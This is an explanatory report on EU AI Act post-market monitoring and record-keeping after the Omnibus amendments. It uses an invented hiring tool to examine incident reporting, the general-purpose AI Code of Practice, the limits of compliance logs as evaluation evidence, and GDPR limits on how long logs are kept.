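According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, the postponement covers only Chapter III, which contains the rules on data, documentation and logs. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents, in Articles 72 and 73, belong to Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, these duties concern only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that define such systems. The most natural reading is that the provider of a hiring tool does not yet need a monitoring system, because its tool is not yet legally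 high-risk.

Many tools may escape the duties for much longer. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the tool's design. The EU intended this exemption to spare companies from reworking products already on sale, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design, even if applicants and jobs have changed so much that the tool has become less accurate. The FDA's change plans, by contrast, make it easier for companies to update medical AI.

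The Commission's template for monitoring plans is due only three months before the duties begin for hiring tools. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance that includes a voluntary template, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. This is reasonable because a hiring tool and an exam-marking tool fail in different ways. But if two providers of hiring tools define errors differently, an employer cannot use their monitoring results to choose between them.

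Technical standards are also late, which the EU gave as a main reason for the postponement. White & Case reported after the Omnibus took effect that many standards and guidelines were still in development. Standards bodies are drafting a standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the provider of a hiring tool has to decide what to log without being sure that the authorities will agree.

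### The Code of Practice for the largest models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have duties after release. The Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

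The Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it that year. The Omnibus notes that following such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, although companies can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

After release, companies that signed the Code monitor whether a model's systemic risks are still acceptable. They can collect users' feedback, pay people who find faults, watch public forums for misuse, or analyse logs with methods that protect privacy, as Anthropic does with Clio. They also commit to giving independent evaluators free access to their models, with some exceptions. If new evidence undermines a company's case that a model is acceptably safe, the company must update the model's report and send it to the AI Office, the Commission body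 that supervises these companies. It normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

The Code also sets deadlines for a company's initial report on a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

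| | High-risk rules | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A system with a stated purpose, such as a hiring tool | A general-purpose model with many uses |
| Aim of monitoring | Check that the system still meets the Act's requirements | Check that systemic risks are still acceptable |
| Logs | Automatic, kept for at least six months | One of several sources the company can choose |
| Regular review | At intervals the provider plans | Usually every six months for the most capable models |
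| Position in December 2026 | Main duties not yet in force | In use, though voluntary |

A hiring tool built on one of these models could have a fault that neither the model's developer nor the tool's provider notices. The developer would be looking for dangers such as help with weapons, not for unfair scores in one employer's product. The provider would check the scores but might not know that the developer had changed the model or the software that runs it. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. An agreement to announce every change to the service would help, although it would not have covered faults such as those in Claude's servers, which Anthropic itself took weeks to find.

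### Whether compliance records can show how well a system works

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that even years of correct logs and incident reports are often not valid evidence that a provider's tool is more accurate or fairer than a competitor's, because the records were collected for another purpose.

One of its examples is California's reports on disengagements, in which a test car stops driving itself or its safety driver takes over. Companies tested different vehicles on different roads, so a low rate might have been due to better software or easier streets. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and driving outside California, and the state has since changed its reporting rules. California's vehicle agency describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

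NHTSA's national crash reports are closer to what the public cares about, but they have other weaknesses. Companies differ in how much they learn about crashes, early reports may contain unverified information, and several reports may describe the same crash. The reports also lack mileage. Waymo publishes its own mileage, but according to the paper, a company with the best access to the evidence also has an interest in the result.

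The paper therefore proposes an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions behind a comparison. Evaluators would start with the claim and then decide what evidence it needs, instead of starting with the data they have. The contract has five parts, which the table applies to the invented hiring tool.

| What the contract must establish | How the hiring tool's records could mislead |
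|---|---|
| The measurement represents the ability in question | Recruiters accept 95% of recommendations, perhaps because they rarely check them |
| The number of opportunities for failure is known | Twelve complaints could come from 100 applicants or from 10,000 |
| The claim is limited to the conditions of use | Good results for warehouse jobs may not hold for nursing |
| The way events enter the record is documented | The log shows how people performed only if the employer hired them |
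| Others can examine access to data and choice of comparison | The provider publishes results only from satisfied employers |

The fourth problem is particularly serious for a hiring tool. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the tool recommends 200 for interview, and interviewers judge 160 of them (80%) qualified. If 80% of the 800 rejected applicants were also qualified, the employer could have done just as well by drawing 200 names at random. The employer cannot tell from the log whether the tool is better than random selection, however many years of entries the log contains.

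The employer could solve this problem by planning ahead to interview a random 50 of the rejected applicants, without telling the interviewers who had scored well. If 20 of the 50 (40%) were qualified, the 95% confidence interval would be about 28% to 54%. That is well below 80%, so the tool would be selecting better applicants. The employer could not recover this information from the log later, which supports the paper's advice to design the evaluation before deployment. The Commission could recommend such samples in its guidance on monitoring plans.

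The paper presents no new data, and all its detailed evidence comes from driving. It describes the contract as only a concept that may not suit every field. The IIHS study of driverless cars shows that researchers can sometimes repair compliance data by cleaning the reports and adding mileage. The main obstacle is therefore missing information, and records collected for purposes other than evaluation can still be usable.

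Defenders of logging can also reply that many important claims can be proved without comparing cases. To show that the tool rejected a nurse because it misread her Polish diploma, an investigator needs one good record, not a representative sample. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, explains how to support such investigations. A log of each use lets engineers identify the input that caused the unwanted result. Unique identifiers for datasets and training runs let them find the data used to train that version of the tool and reconstruct how it was built. If the provider discovers that it trained the tool on almost no foreign diplomas, it can correct the fault and search the remaining logs for other people it affected.

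*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* also accepts that operational records are valuable for detecting incidents, finding faults and improving systems. The two positions conflict only when someone uses a record of individual failures to rank products or estimate how often they fail.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures arise because nobody is sure who is responsible, or because the person who should check the system doesn't really do so. The nurse's log might show that a recruiter approved her rejection at 10:42, but it would not show whether the recruiter had opened her application or knew that recruiters were allowed to overrule the tool. Without that information, an investigator could establish what the software did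 but not whether the employer's human oversight had worked.

### Personal data in the logs

Logs of a hiring tool raise the same privacy conflict as logs of chatbot conversations. To find out why the tool misread the diploma, engineers need the application itself, which includes the nurse's name, education and career. The provider could keep only the facts the tool extracted, such as "no nursing qualification", but engineers couldn't tell from those alone that the tool had made a mistake.

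The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if data-protection law provides otherwise. An employer therefore cannot cite the AI Act as a reason to keep every application indefinitely. It could justify keeping some records longer to defend itself against claims, but the possibility of studying drift in the future is a much weaker reason. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which White & Case describes as still under negotiation.

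Checking for discrimination requires even more sensitive information, such as health or ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, permits companies to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if the data are strictly necessary and anonymous or artificial data would not be adequate. Companies cannot pass the data to anyone else, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

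Keeping logs for only a short time can make discrimination hard to detect. Suppose an employer's AI tool screens 600 job applications in six months, 30 of them from disabled people. It recommends 20% of the other applicants but only 3 of these 30, or 10%. If its true rate for disabled applicants were also 20%, a result this low would occur by chance about 12% of the time. At the same rates, three years of logs would show 18 of 180 disabled applicants recommended, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

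The provider could reach the same numbers in six months by combining results from six similar employers. Article 4a would probably stop the employers from sending it their applicants' health data, but each could do the counting itself and send only four totals: the number of disabled applicants, the number of other applicants, and how many of each the tool recommended. The provider could keep the combined counts after the employers had deleted the personal data, and use them to compare one version of the tool with the next. But a later investigator would no longer have the records needed to check the counts or find out why the tool had rejected a particular person.
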